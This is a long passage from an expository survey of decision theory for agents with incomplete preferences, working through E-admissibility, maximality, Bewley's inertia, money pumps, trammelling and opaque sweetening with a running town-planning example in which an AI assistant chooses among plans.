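| Ignorance | 1, perhaps 3 | A guess at the true ranking | Poor, since a set leaves out how likely each guess is |
| Incomparability | None | One standard that nobody can trade off against the others | Good |
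| Chang's parity | None | One way of balancing the respects | Poor, since tiny changes can create or remove a gap |
| Vagueness | 1 and 3 | One precise meaning of "better" | Good, though a set has sharp edges and vague words do not |
| Permissible preferences | None | One ranking that a person may hold | Good if each permissible ranking is complete |

The choice of reading can affect what an optimizer does. If the council believes that either u1 or u2 is the true ranking, thinks each equally likely, and trusts that their units are comparable, it has reason to maximize the expected score and build plan B, which has the highest average. If it treats "better for the town" as vague and settles borderline cases by picking either function at will, it gets plan A or plan B. The more cautious rule of acting only on improvements that both functions agree on makes most sense if the plans are incomparable,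 or if the council does not want to risk the site on a guess.

A set of rankings can also cause problems if the rankings are themselves incomplete. Brian Hedden shows that a common way of stating unanimity, which requires that an option be better for one person and *not worse* for everyone else, then produces cycles. Suppose three residents each prefer a repaired cottage to an unrepaired one and cannot rank a garden against either. The first plan gives them, in order, an unrepaired cottage, a garden and a repaired cottage. The second gives them a repaired cottage, an unrepaired cottage and a garden. The third gives them a garden, a repaired cottage and an unrepaired cottage. Moving from the first plan to the second is better for the first resident and not worse for the others. Moving from the second to the third is better for the second resident and not worse for the others, and moving from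 the third back to the first is better for the third resident and not worse for the others. The second plan is therefore "better" than the first, the third "better" than the second, and the first "better" than the third. Requiring that the new plan be *at least as good* for everyone else blocks every step, because a garden is not at least as good as either cottage.

### The case from ordinary language

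Dorr and colleagues offer vagueness as an alternative, but they also argue that the grammar of comparison rules out incomparability. Their first argument concerns inferences such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's. So Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." This sounds valid, but it would fail if the two papers could be incomparable. By contrast, everyone knows that parthood is incomplete, and nobody infers from "My carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

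Dorr and colleagues object to the explanation that people rely on a habit that works for most pairs of papers. They argue that many inferences reach a true conclusion in most cases without seeming valid. Most food is not pecan pie, but "This is food, so it is not a pecan pie" does not sound like a good argument.

Their second argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, on which x is better than y if x is good and y is not. Suppose there is a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 more than the last. If gaps are as common as the small-improvement argument suggests, then for any two neighbors in this series there is some law career that is neither better nor worse than either. If the higher-paid clarinet career is good, the law career must be good too, since otherwise the clarinet career would be better than it. But then the lower-paid clarinet career must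 also be good, since otherwise the law career would be better. Repeating this step along the series leads to the absurd result that if any clarinet career is good, all of them are.

The unanimity test does not satisfy a principle of this form. Plan C is a unanimous improvement on the default and plan A is not, but C is not better than A, because A scores 10 on u1. If "good" meant "an improvement on what we have under every admissible function", Strong Monotonicity would be false and the argument would fail at its first step. Dorr and colleagues would presumably answer that "good" does not mean this in English, where it seems obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of gaps by responding to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. It responds only to those arguments, not to the one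 about Taylor's and Kyle's papers.

Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the small-improvement argument proves too much. The head of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that adding one more teaching job to one CV would then have to make it better than the other. One explanation they offer is that people use "equally good" by a coarse standard that ignores small differences, and switch to a finer standard when someone mentions the extra $1,000. Premises 1 and 3 would then be true by the coarse standard and premise 2 by the fine one, but no single standard would make all three true.

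If they are right about English, the council still has no exchange rate between homes and land. It would be vague which complete ranking of the plans is correct, and the set of utility functions would represent the candidates. The dispute over grammar therefore matters less to someone designing an optimizer than to a philosopher of value.

### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Economists have tried to detect incomplete preferences in behavior, which requires an experiment where people who cannot compare two options act differently from people who are indifferent between them. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, since either lottery will do. They found preferences to be significantly incomplete. But a person with complete preferences may also pay for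 a delay if they expect to learn something or change their mind, so the result depends on the assumption that subjects paid to wait because they could not compare the lotteries.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) instead uses a design that penalizes subjects for changing their choices. Subjects receive some money, see a series of menus and may choose several items from each. At the end, a random draw selects one menu for payment. A subject who chose everything on it receives a random item and keeps all the money, so reporting a tie costs nothing. A subject who chose only some of the items now picks one, and loses part of the money if it was not among the earlier choices.

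In the first experiment of Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, about half of the participants made choices that do not fit complete preferences combined with *certainty independence*, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same sure prize not change a person's preference between them. A 2019 version of the paper adds that about half of the subjects behaved consistently with a model in which a person considers several estimates of the odds and prefers one gamble only if it does well enough under all of them. Mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference did not explain the pattern.

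People with complete preferences may also violate certainty independence, for instance because they like to randomize as a hedge against bad luck. The share of participants with real gaps in their preferences may therefore be smaller than the half whose choices call for an explanation. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to separate the two groups.

The gaps in that model come from not knowing the odds, whereas the town's gap concerns what matters. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects to rank gambles and paid them according to preferences estimated from the rankings. About 40 percent reported being unable to compare some pair, though infrequently. Such reports were similarly common whether subjects' beliefs were precise or imprecise, and also when the odds were known, which suggests that they came more from unsettled tastes than from unsettled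 beliefs. Forcing subjects to choose produced more inconsistent choices.

*Difficult Decisions* addresses a wider range of rival explanations by setting bounds on the choices that very general classes of complete preferences could produce. Choices outside these bounds indicate an inability to rank the options. In the experiment, choices that violated standard expected utility theory usually fell outside these wider bounds too. But these choices were also associated with deliberate randomization, which is hard to separate from an inability to rank even with this design. Inconsistent choices alone are weaker evidence of an inability to rank. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that many researchers read this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But someone who is indifferent, careless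 or still learning would do the same.

Measuring a person's set of utility functions would be more useful to a designer than showing that the set has more than one member. Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a design for measuring it in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*. Subjects go through lists of choices between lotteries and may defer some of them. The choices a subject defers in each list give a range for the utility of an outcome, whereas the classical method of von Neumann and Morgenstern would give a single number.

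Even a careful measurement of this kind assumes that the person's preferences are transitive, because any ranking by unanimity is transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices in which completeness and transitivity fail together. No set of utility functions, however large, can reproduce all the preferences of people who choose this way. Theories that use several utility functions drop completeness but keep transitivity, while theories based on regret drop transitivity but keep completeness. A model that drops both is coherent in principle, but nobody has yet tested one against data.

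## 1974 to 2007: Which options may be chosen when the utility functions disagree

An ordinary optimizer's choice function returns only the highest-scoring option on a menu and any exact ties. When the agent has a set of utility functions, the choice function can return several options that are not tied. In *Archimedean Choice Functions*, De Bock (2020) interprets this to mean that the agent has reason to reject every other option but too little information to choose among those that remain.

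The rule that permitted plans A and B and excluded both compromises is *E-admissibility* (E for "expectation"). It is the core of the decision theory of the philosopher Isaac Levi, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes as a prominent defender of indeterminate probabilities since the 1970s. Its main rival is *maximality*. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999) names the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley among maximality's supporters. A cruder rule, *interval dominance*, compares only the ranges of the options' scores. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 2013), a paper from the mid-1980s, calls it the natural way to order options whose utilities are intervals.

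In the definitions below, x is the option under test and U is the admissible set.

| Rule | The agent may choose x if | Plans permitted by u1 and u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | for every rival y, the best score of x is at least the worst score of y | A, B, C, D, E |
| Maximality | for every rival y, some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) | A, B, C, D |
| E-admissibility | some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every rival y | A, B |

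Interval dominance drops N because N's best score, 4, is below C's worst score, 5. It keeps E, whose best score is 5.5, even though C beats E under both functions. Maximality compares plans under one function at a time, so it drops E as well.

An option is maximal if, for every rival, some function scores it at least as high, whereas E-admissibility requires a single function that scores it at least as high as every rival. Plan C is maximal because it scores higher than B, D, E and N on u1, and higher than A on u2. It is not E-admissible, because neither function ranks it first. Adding every weighted average of u1 and u2 to the set does not make C or D E-admissible, because A or B has the highest average at every weight. If D scored 5 and 8, adding the averages would make it E-admissible, because it would have the highest average at weights near 0.6, although neither u1 nor u2 ranks it first.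 Including averages can therefore change which options are E-admissible, but not which are maximal. Levi's original definition required the set to contain all averages of its members. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) drop that requirement in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*.

### Why each list contains the next

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If x is best under some utility function u in the set, no other option beats x under u, so none beats x under every function.

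Every maximal option also passes interval dominance. If x fails it, some y has a worst score above x's best score. Then y scores higher than x under every function, so x is not maximal.

In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (2018, first published in 2007), Troffaes proves this chain and adds that a maximin choice is always maximal. If a rival beat it under every function, the rival would have a higher worst score, and maximin would have picked the rival. The same reasoning covers minimax regret, since the rival would have a smaller regret under every function. In the town, maximin picks C and minimax regret picks D. Both are maximal, but neither is E-admissible.

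Troffaes also points out that the three rules permit fewer options as the set gets smaller. Conversely, adding a utility function can make an option permissible but can never rule one out, which limits the protection these rules offer. Suppose the council discovers the flood reading, u3, on which C scores -20 and N scores 5, and adds it to the set. Maximality still permits C, because C still beats each rival on u1 or u2, and it now permits N as well. If options are instead compared with the default, N, adding u3 counts against C, which is no longer a unanimous improvement on N.

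### From sets of probabilities to sets of utility functions

Most of the literature on these rules concerns an agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The mathematics also applies to sets of utility functions because a weighted average of utilities has the same form as an expected value. If an option pays f(1) in one state of the world and f(2) in another, and the first state has probability p, its expected value is p f(1) + (1 − p) f(2). The weighted average w u1(x) + (1 − w) u2(x) has utilities in place of the payoffs and a weight in place of the probability. A theorem about a set of probabilities for two states is thus also a theorem about a set of weighted averages of two utility functions.

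Levi defines both rules for sets of utility functions and treats uncertain facts as a special case. Under his *cross-product rule*, the agent combines every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. Starting instead from imprecise probability, Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) report in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory* that a leading theory in that field essentially coincides with a classic theory of expected utility, once the expected utility theory allows for sets of probabilities and utilities.

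The analogy fails where units matter, as it did for maximin. Interval dominance compares one plan's score on u1 with another plan's score on u2, so it depends on the units. If the council halves every u2 score, the highest worst score becomes 3.75, for plan D. N's best score is still 4, so interval dominance now permits N. Maximality compares scores only within each function, so it permits the same four plans as before. E-admissibility with all weighted averages also gives the same answer as before, since halving u2 only changes which weight goes with which ranking. But if the council admits only some weights, such as those between 0.3 and 0.7, their meaning depends on the units.

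### What randomizing does

As the discussion of independence showed, a lottery between the two extreme plans can beat either compromise. For example, a lottery that gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 averages 5.2 on u1 and 7.2 on u2, which beats C on both. If the council may use such lotteries, C and D are no longer maximal, and both rules allow it to choose only A, B or a lottery between them.

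With each plan drawn as a point, its u1 score on the horizontal axis and its u2 score on the vertical axis, the lotteries between A and B form the straight line from (10, 0) to (2, 12). C and D lie below this line, so for each of them some lottery between A and B scores higher on both u1 and u2. A plan scoring 5 on u1 and 8 on u2 would lie above the line, and no lottery between A and B would beat it.

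In general, the lotteries over a menu fill a region without dents. An option that no lottery beats lies on the region's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights under which the option is best. This idea underlies a theorem of Walley's, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues restate in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. According to the theorem, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options if the menu contains every lottery over its options and the set of probabilities is convex (it contains all averages of its members) and closed (it includes its own boundary).

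The set must be both convex and closed. If the town's set contains only u1 and u2, without their averages, the lottery with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 is maximal but best under neither function. Schervish and colleagues give an example with a convex set that lacks part of its boundary. Three options tie at a missing boundary point, which is the only point where one of them would be best. That option is therefore not E-admissible, yet no lottery over the other two beats it throughout the set. This exception matters little in practice, because a designer who starts from a finite list of utility functions and adds all their averages always has a closed set.

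The theorem also assumes that averages of scores are meaningful and that the agent does not mind that each draw produces one of the extreme plans.

### Should a compromise be permitted?

Levi did not think lotteries settle the matter, because he held that most menus do not contain all of them. If menus normally did, he observed, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. His argument against maximality concerns menus without lotteries.

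Levi compares two versions of a bet on which of two hypotheses is true. In the first version, G1 pays $55 if the first hypothesis is true and loses $45 if the second is. G2 does the reverse, and R pays nothing. The agent regards every probability as permissible. At a probability of one half, G1 and G2 are each worth $5 on average, and at any other probability one of them is worth more, so R is never best. In the second version, the gain is $45 and the loss $55, so R is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore excludes R in the first version and permits it in the second. Maximality compares options only in pairs, and in both versions no option beats another at every probability, so it permits all three in both. Levi considers this a serious defect, since maximality ignores how much the agent stands to gain and lose.

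The town's C and D are in the same position as R in the first version. If the council believes that one exchange rate between homes and land is correct but does not know which, Levi's argument is strong. Whatever the rate is, A or B is better than C, so choosing C is certain to be a mistake. Levi extends the argument to agents who do not believe in a single correct probability. He compares permitting an option that no permissible probability makes best to accepting a proposition one has ruled out. The extension is less convincing for values. If the residents have no exchange rate at all, the fact that no exchange rate would make C the best plan is hardly an objection to it.

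Sen's distinction between *optimal* and *maximal* options supports the more permissive rule. An optimal option is at least as good as every rival, whereas a maximal option is one that no rival beats. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls optimal options "greatest" and notes that they are always maximal, but that maximal options are not always optimal. The town has no optimal plan, because no plan is at least as good as all the others on both functions, so an agent that insisted on an optimal plan would have nothing to choose. Maximality requires only that the agent not pass over a better option, which makes sense without any exchange rate.

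De Bock characterizes the two rules with a shared set of axioms plus one more for each. Maximality is *binary*, meaning that an agent may choose x from a menu exactly when it may choose x in a two-way choice against each rival. E-admissibility is not binary, since in the town it permits C against each of the other five plans separately but not against all of them together. It instead satisfies *mixing*, which implies that an agent that would reject an option when lotteries over its rivals are on the menu must also reject it when only the rivals themselves are. De Bock proves that the two rules agree on all menus only if the set has a single member.

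So the choice between the rules depends largely on whether a lottery that the agent cannot use should count against C. An example from Schervish and colleagues shows how large the loss from ignoring such lotteries can be. Option f pays 1 in one state and nothing in the other, g does the reverse, and h pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximality permits h, and would still permit it at a payoff of 0.26, although a fair coin toss between f and g has an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin, the loss is only 0.05, because one bet pays 2.35 for certain and a lottery over two others averages 2.4 however the coin lands. Permitting h at 0.26 is plainly wasteful for an agent that can toss its own coin and accepts either result, but a sure compromise may be worth the lower average to a town that has to live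 with the result.

E-admissibility does not by itself protect against Goodhart failures. When every weighted average is admitted, it permits exactly the plans that a weighted sum could have selected, and maximality permits those plans and the compromises. Protection requires comparing plans with the default, N, and the order of the steps matters. If the council first removes every plan that is not a unanimous improvement on N, then C, D and E remain, and both rules permit C and D. If it applies E-admissibility first, only A and B remain, and neither is a unanimous improvement. The assistant must then keep the default, although the original menu included three unanimous improvements.

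### Levi's second stage

When several options are E-admissible, Levi's theory applies further tests in sequence, each choosing only among the options that passed the earlier ones. Schervish and colleagues describe E-admissibility as the first test and mention a "security index" as a later one. An agent concerned with security might, for instance, compare the worst scores of the remaining options. In the town, this agent would choose B, because its worst score is 2 and A's is 0. Maximin on the full menu picks C, but Levi's sequence considers security only after E-admissibility has ruled out compromises such as C.

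Loui and colleagues object to second-stage tests in general. Maximin, minimax regret and similar rules count as weak methods because they don't use probabilities, and each is inappropriate in some situations. They write that nobody has said which test suits which situation.

They propose narrowing the set instead, by accepting a greater risk of error. Suppose someone finds a berry and must decide whether to eat it. A good berry is worth 10 and a bad one -30, while not eating is worth -10 if the person later gets hungry and 0 otherwise. All four berries eaten so far were good, and the person got hungry on three of 14 earlier trips. At 99 percent confidence, the expected utility of eating lies between -16.8 and 10, and that of not eating between -5.5 and 0, so neither option is interval dominant. At 75 percent confidence, the intervals are 0 to 10 and -3 to -1.5, so the person should eat the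 berry. The agent uses the highest confidence level that gives an answer, and reaches no verdict if no tolerable level gives one. This suits uncertainty about berries, which more data can reduce. It is harder to apply to homes and meadows, because a gap in values has no error rate for the council to tolerate.

### Computing the permitted options

Comparing six plans under two utility functions takes only simple arithmetic. The work grows when the set of utility functions is infinite, for example when it contains all weighted averages whose weights satisfy a list of linear constraints. To check whether y beats x under every function in the set, a program must find y's smallest lead over x. This is a *linear program*, a standard problem in which a computer minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

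For a menu of k options, interval dominance takes 2k − 1 linear programs, one for each of the options' best and worst scores except one. Maximality can take k(k − 1), one for each ordered pair of options. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, halve this by first sorting the options under one member of the set. An option that scores lower than another under that member can't beat it under every member, so the algorithm can skip half the comparisons. With 1,000 options, the maximum falls from 999,000 programs to 499,500, compared with 1,999 for interval dominance. E-admissibility takes only one program per option, though with more constraints. If the agent may randomize, Troffaes gives a worst case of k! programs, or 720 for six options, but the number is usually much smaller.

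Every maximal option passes interval dominance, which takes less computation to check, so Troffaes suggested using it to discard options before testing the rest for maximality. Nakharutai and colleagues tried this on randomly generated problems. The filter helped only one of the three algorithms they compared, and their own algorithm, run without the filter, was the fastest in every scenario.

### Choices made in several steps

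Troffaes also notes that interval dominance does not work with *dynamic programming*, the method programs usually use to choose plans that unfold over time. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, discards poor continuations, and then looks for the best way of reaching those that remain, which saves a great deal of computation.

The town's scores show why. As a final step, C interval-dominates N, so a program working backwards would discard N. Now suppose an earlier step, such as planting trees along the river, adds nothing on u1 and 3 points on u2 whichever plan follows. The course of action ending in C then scores 5 and 9, and the one ending in N scores 4 and 7. Because N's best score, 7, is now above C's worst, 5, interval dominance applied to whole courses of action permits the one ending in N, which the program has already discarded. Maximality avoids this because adding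 the same scores to both plans leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Maximin has a different weakness, which Schervish and colleagues call sequential incoherence. An agent who follows it may make a plan and then not carry it out. Suppose a coin toss will either commit the town to A or let the council choose between C and D. Before the toss, planning to choose C gives expected scores of 7.5 and 3, and planning to choose D gives 7.25 and 3.75, so maximin selects the plan to choose D. If the council then gets to choose, the worst scores are 5 for C and 4.5 for D, so maximin selects C. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both C and D before and after the toss and never force the council to change its plan.

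### Learning a choice function from data

A designer who wants to use these rules needs a set of utility functions, and few people can write theirs down. Decadt and colleagues start instead from a list of options that the agent says it would reject from particular menus. They find all the probabilities that fit the list and apply E-admissibility with that set to new menus. The method is cautious because it rejects only what the list implies, but its conclusions depend on treating every rejection as evidence about weights. Suppose the council says it would reject A from a menu of A, C and D. Under a weighted average, this means that the weight on u1 is below about 0.58. At every such weight, B is the best of the town's six plans, so the method permits only B. It would do so even if the council had rejected A because it dislikes extreme plans, although B is the opposite extreme.

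Other researchers estimate the utility functions themselves from people's choices, which may include several options from one menu. A shopper might keep two of five laptops, for example, without saying which laptop beat which. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a neural network to give each option several hidden scores, so that the chosen options are those that no rival beats on every score. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, make the same assumption, which amounts to maximality, but their statistical model also estimates how certain each score is.

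Benavoli and colleagues tested the model on five engineering datasets, including one on 3D printing, using three measured properties of each object as its utility functions. The model predicted between 88 and 93 percent of unseen choices correctly. They also forced a single answer wherever the three functions disagreed and trained three standard models on the results. Those models reached 73 to 84 percent when a coin flip decided the answer, and 80 to 93 percent when the majority of the three functions did. The new model also correctly identified that there were three functions in every dataset. Because a formula generated the choices, these results show that the method recovers a set of utility functions from choices that follow maximality, but not that people choose that way.

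*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses this approach to predict how likely each possible set of permitted options is for any new menu. In their paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, but only up to a transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Such data can show that D is better than C for open land, but not by how much. The order is enough for maximality when the options are sure outcomes, but not for E-admissibility with weighted averages. If the learner returned the square root of u2 instead of u2, every plan would keep its place in the order, but D would become the best plan at weights on u1 between about 0.23 and 0.33, and Levi's rule would then permit it.

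## 1986 to 2024: What to do when no option is better, from staying put to choosing at random

When a choice rule permits several options, an agent can still carry out only one. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences keep its status quo unless it prefers an alternative. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a working paper published in a journal in 2002, dropped the completeness assumption and added this rule as an *inertia assumption*.

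### Inertia in markets

Bewley wanted to make precise the distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley's agent has one utility function and a range of probabilities. It prefers one gamble to another only if the first has the higher expected utility at every probability in the range.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the town floods next year, and Ann puts the chance of a flood somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. She will buy the ticket only below 30 cents and sell it only above 50 cents, and at prices in between she does nothing. Ben's range is 40 to 60 percent, so he will buy only below 40 cents and sell only above 60. No price would lead either of them to trade with the other. If Ann instead put the chance at exactly 40 percent and Ben at exactly 50 percent, both would expect to gain if she sold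 him the ticket for 45 cents. This inertia can explain why people with different opinions so seldom bet against each other, which is puzzling if everyone has exact probabilities.

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, considers the rule as a model for central banks. It presents inertia as a way to keep an agent with incomplete preferences from making a series of inconsistent decisions. Fewer alternatives beat the status quo as the range of probabilities widens.

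Another complication the paper notes is that a mixture of two gambles can beat the status quo when neither gamble does, as a coin toss between plans A and B beats N. The rule also doesn't determine which alternative to choose when several beat the status quo, as C, D and E do for the town.

### How the default decides the outcome

With a set of utility functions in place of a range of probabilities, inertia is almost the same as the test of unanimous improvement. The only difference is that Bewley's version requires a gain on every function, while the town's test accepts a tie on one of them. In either form, the result depends on what counts as the default. N's scores of 4 and 4 assume that the site will stay as it is, but doing nothing new could lead to other outcomes:

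| What happens if the council does nothing new | Scores on u1 and u2 | Plans that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| The site stays as it is (N) | 4 and 4 | C, D, E |
| The cottages collapse for lack of repairs | 1.5 and 4 | B, C, D, E |
| The council has signed a contract for A, which goes ahead | 10 and 0 | None |
| Work has begun on E, and continues | 4.2 and 5.5 | C, D |

A developer can secure A by persuading the council to sign for it before the assistant starts work. No other plan matches A's score on u1, so the assistant will not move away from it. Residents who want a large park can let the cottages rot until B becomes a unanimous improvement. AI researchers who compare an AI system's policies with inaction also have to decide what counts as inaction.

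The order in which plans arrive matters too. If C arrives first, the council leaves N for C and then turns down D, because D is worse on u1. If D arrives first, the council adopts D and then turns down C. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose which plan is adopted, but cannot leave the town worse off than at N on either function, since the council accepts only improvements.

### The money pump

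The standard argument against agents with preference gaps is a *money pump*, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Suppose the town also owns a building plot with a spare strip of ground beside it. The plot scores 5.5 on u1 and 2.5 on u2 with the strip (X+), and 5 and 2 without it (X). A dealer owns a water meadow (Y) that scores 2 and 5, so the council cannot rank Y against either X+ or X.

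The dealer offers Y for X+, and the council agrees, since Y is not worse than X+. The dealer then offers X for Y, and the council agrees again, since X is not worse than Y. The town now has its old plot back without the strip and has lost half a point on both functions.

The council's preferences allowed this loss but did not require it, since the council could have refused either swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a pump *non-forcing* and considers it a poor way to make money. The council may stop after the first swap, and the dealer will then only have exchanged a meadow for a plot.

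A council that follows the inertia rule refuses the first swap. No series of offers can leave it worse off, because every swap it accepts raises its scores. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) uses the same idea to explain why people are often reluctant to trade what they own. Behavioral economists usually assume that a person's preferences change with their possessions, which makes it impossible to judge whether a trade made the person better or worse off. Mandler instead assumes that the preferences stay the same but are incomplete. The owners of X+ and Y each keep their own plot because neither regards the other plot as better.

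A council that stays put can miss an improvement, however. Suppose it has X, and the dealer offers to swap X for Y and then Y for X+. If the council judges each swap on its own, it refuses the first and never gets the strip. The AI researcher John Wentworth once used an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom pizza, in either direction, as an example of harmless incompleteness. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with Lorell, withdraws that claim and argues that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy by the agent's own standards. In the council's case, it avoids the loss if it judges the two swaps together, because they take it from X to X+.

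### Remembering what one has refused

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, proposes an extra rule that protects agents without making them stay put. Under this rule, an agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. A council that has given up X+ for Y may keep Y, but it must refuse X.

This rule never forces the council to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the council knows which offers are coming. The rule would do so only if Y were worse than X. Y would then also be worse than X+, because X is worse than X+. The first swap could therefore lead only to something worse than X+, and a council that looked ahead would not have made that swap.

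Thornley proposed the rule in reply to Gustafsson, whose book also contains a pump that is meant to be forcing. It needs two more options, X− (4.5 and 1.5) and Y− (1.5 and 4.5), each slightly worse than X and Y. The council holds X+, and the dealer offers X, then X−, then Y, then Y−. Accepting any offer ends the dealing, and refusing all four leaves the council with X+. The council follows a principle of precaution, which forbids taking a risk that could turn out worse than a sure alternative and could not turn out better. It reasons backwards from the last offer:

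1. At the fourth offer, Y− and X+ form a preference gap, so the council might choose either.
2. At the third, refusing Y might therefore lead to Y−, which is worse than Y, and could not lead to anything better than Y. The council would accept Y.
3. At the second, the choice is in effect between X− and Y, another gap, so either might happen.
4. At the first, refusing X might lead to X−, which is worse than X, and could not lead to anything better than X. The council accepts X.

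It has given up the strip for nothing, although it could have kept X+ by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. A council that has refused Y will not take Y−, and one that has refused X will not take X−. Refusing X can then lead only to X+, which is better than X, or to Y, which is not worse. So the principle of precaution now counts against accepting X.

Gustafsson anticipates a reply of this kind and rejects it. By the fourth offer, Y is no longer available, so it should no longer matter that Y− is worse than Y. The council has no preference between X+ and Y−, and he sees nothing irrational in choosing Y−, whatever it refused earlier. He also argues that it doesn't matter how unlikely such a dealer is, because whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on luck.

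Thornley asks how advanced AI systems will behave, which is a different question. An agent with incomplete preferences has a good reason to remember which options it has refused, since it loses nothing by its own standards and is protected from every such pump. For someone designing an agent, this argument seems stronger, because a program can check a list of refused options whether or not rationality requires it. The protection depends on the list, so if a new council takes office halfway through the dealing and doesn't know about the earlier offers, the dealer can start again.

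### Whether such agents come to act as if their preferences were complete

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each step, the agent considers the plans its preferences still permit and picks any that it would not earlier have ranked below another of them. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events occur along the way. If the agent plans afresh at every step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but this assumption is unnecessary if the agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them.

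Petersen then considers the objection that repeated choices would eventually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect he calls *trammelling*. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there, but it could have gone to the water instead and may do so next time.

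Unexpected offers can remove some of this freedom. A council that gave up X+ for Y, thinking the matter closed, must refuse X if the dealer then offers it, although X and Y form a gap. Petersen proves a limit to this effect when comparability is transitive, which means the options fall into groups and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same group. However many choices the agent faces, it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. The building plots form one group and the meadows another, so the council can always choose between the best plot and the best meadow.

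In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent somehow picks one permitted plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that an agent that once chose Y from X+, X and Y may choose X+ when it faces the same menu again, so no single ranking describes it. Wentworth cares less about what the agent might have done than about the preferences its behavior reveals.

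Wentworth's worry is stronger when an agent makes many decisions whose scores add up. Suppose the council gives up 3 points on u1 to gain 1 on u2 at one site, and gives up 3 points on u2 to gain 1 on u1 at another. Each choice falls within a gap, but reversing both would gain 2 points on each function. To avoid this loss, the council must use compatible exchange rates at every site, and the more sites there are, the narrower the range of compatible rates. The council then acts much as if it were maximizing one weighted sum, even though nobody had a reason to choose that weight.

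The council can prevent this by requiring a unanimous improvement at each site separately, but it then misses joint gains. If one proposal gains 3 points on u1 and loses 1 on u2, and another does the opposite, the council refuses both, although together they would gain 2 points on each function.

### Opaque sweetening

Chance creates a different problem for agents with incomplete preferences. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who prefers a slightly sweetened version of each of two options to the original, but has no preference between the sweetened version of one and the original version of the other. Hare writes that "tortured ambivalence" may be a natural description of this attitude.

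In a version with the town's plots, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds the deed to X and which holds the deed to Y. Someone then adds a bonus worth half a point on each function to the left box. The council may take one box without looking inside.

| Box | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | X and bonus: 5.5 and 2.5 | Y and bonus: 2.5 and 5.5 | 4 and 4 |
| Right | Y: 2 and 5 | X: 5 and 2 | 3.5 and 3.5 |

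On average, the left box scores half a point more on both u1 and u2, so the council unanimously favors it when comparing averages. But the council could instead compare the contents in each state of the world. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between X with the bonus and Y. If it landed tails, the choice is between Y with the bonus and X. Both pairs form a gap, so the council knows in advance that it would not prefer the left box if it could see inside both.

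Hare's answer, given in his title, is to take the box with the bonus. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue instead that any decision theory for such agents must satisfy a criterion they call *Competitiveness*. Roughly, it permits an option if the agent is sure that no other option would turn out better, so the council may take either box.

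The two kinds of reasoning differ in whether the agent must use the same utility function in both states. If the agent uses either u1 or u2 throughout, the left box is better on average. An agent who compares the boxes one state at a time can use u2 for heads and u1 for tails, which makes the right box better by 2.5 points in each state. No function in the set favors the right box in both states.

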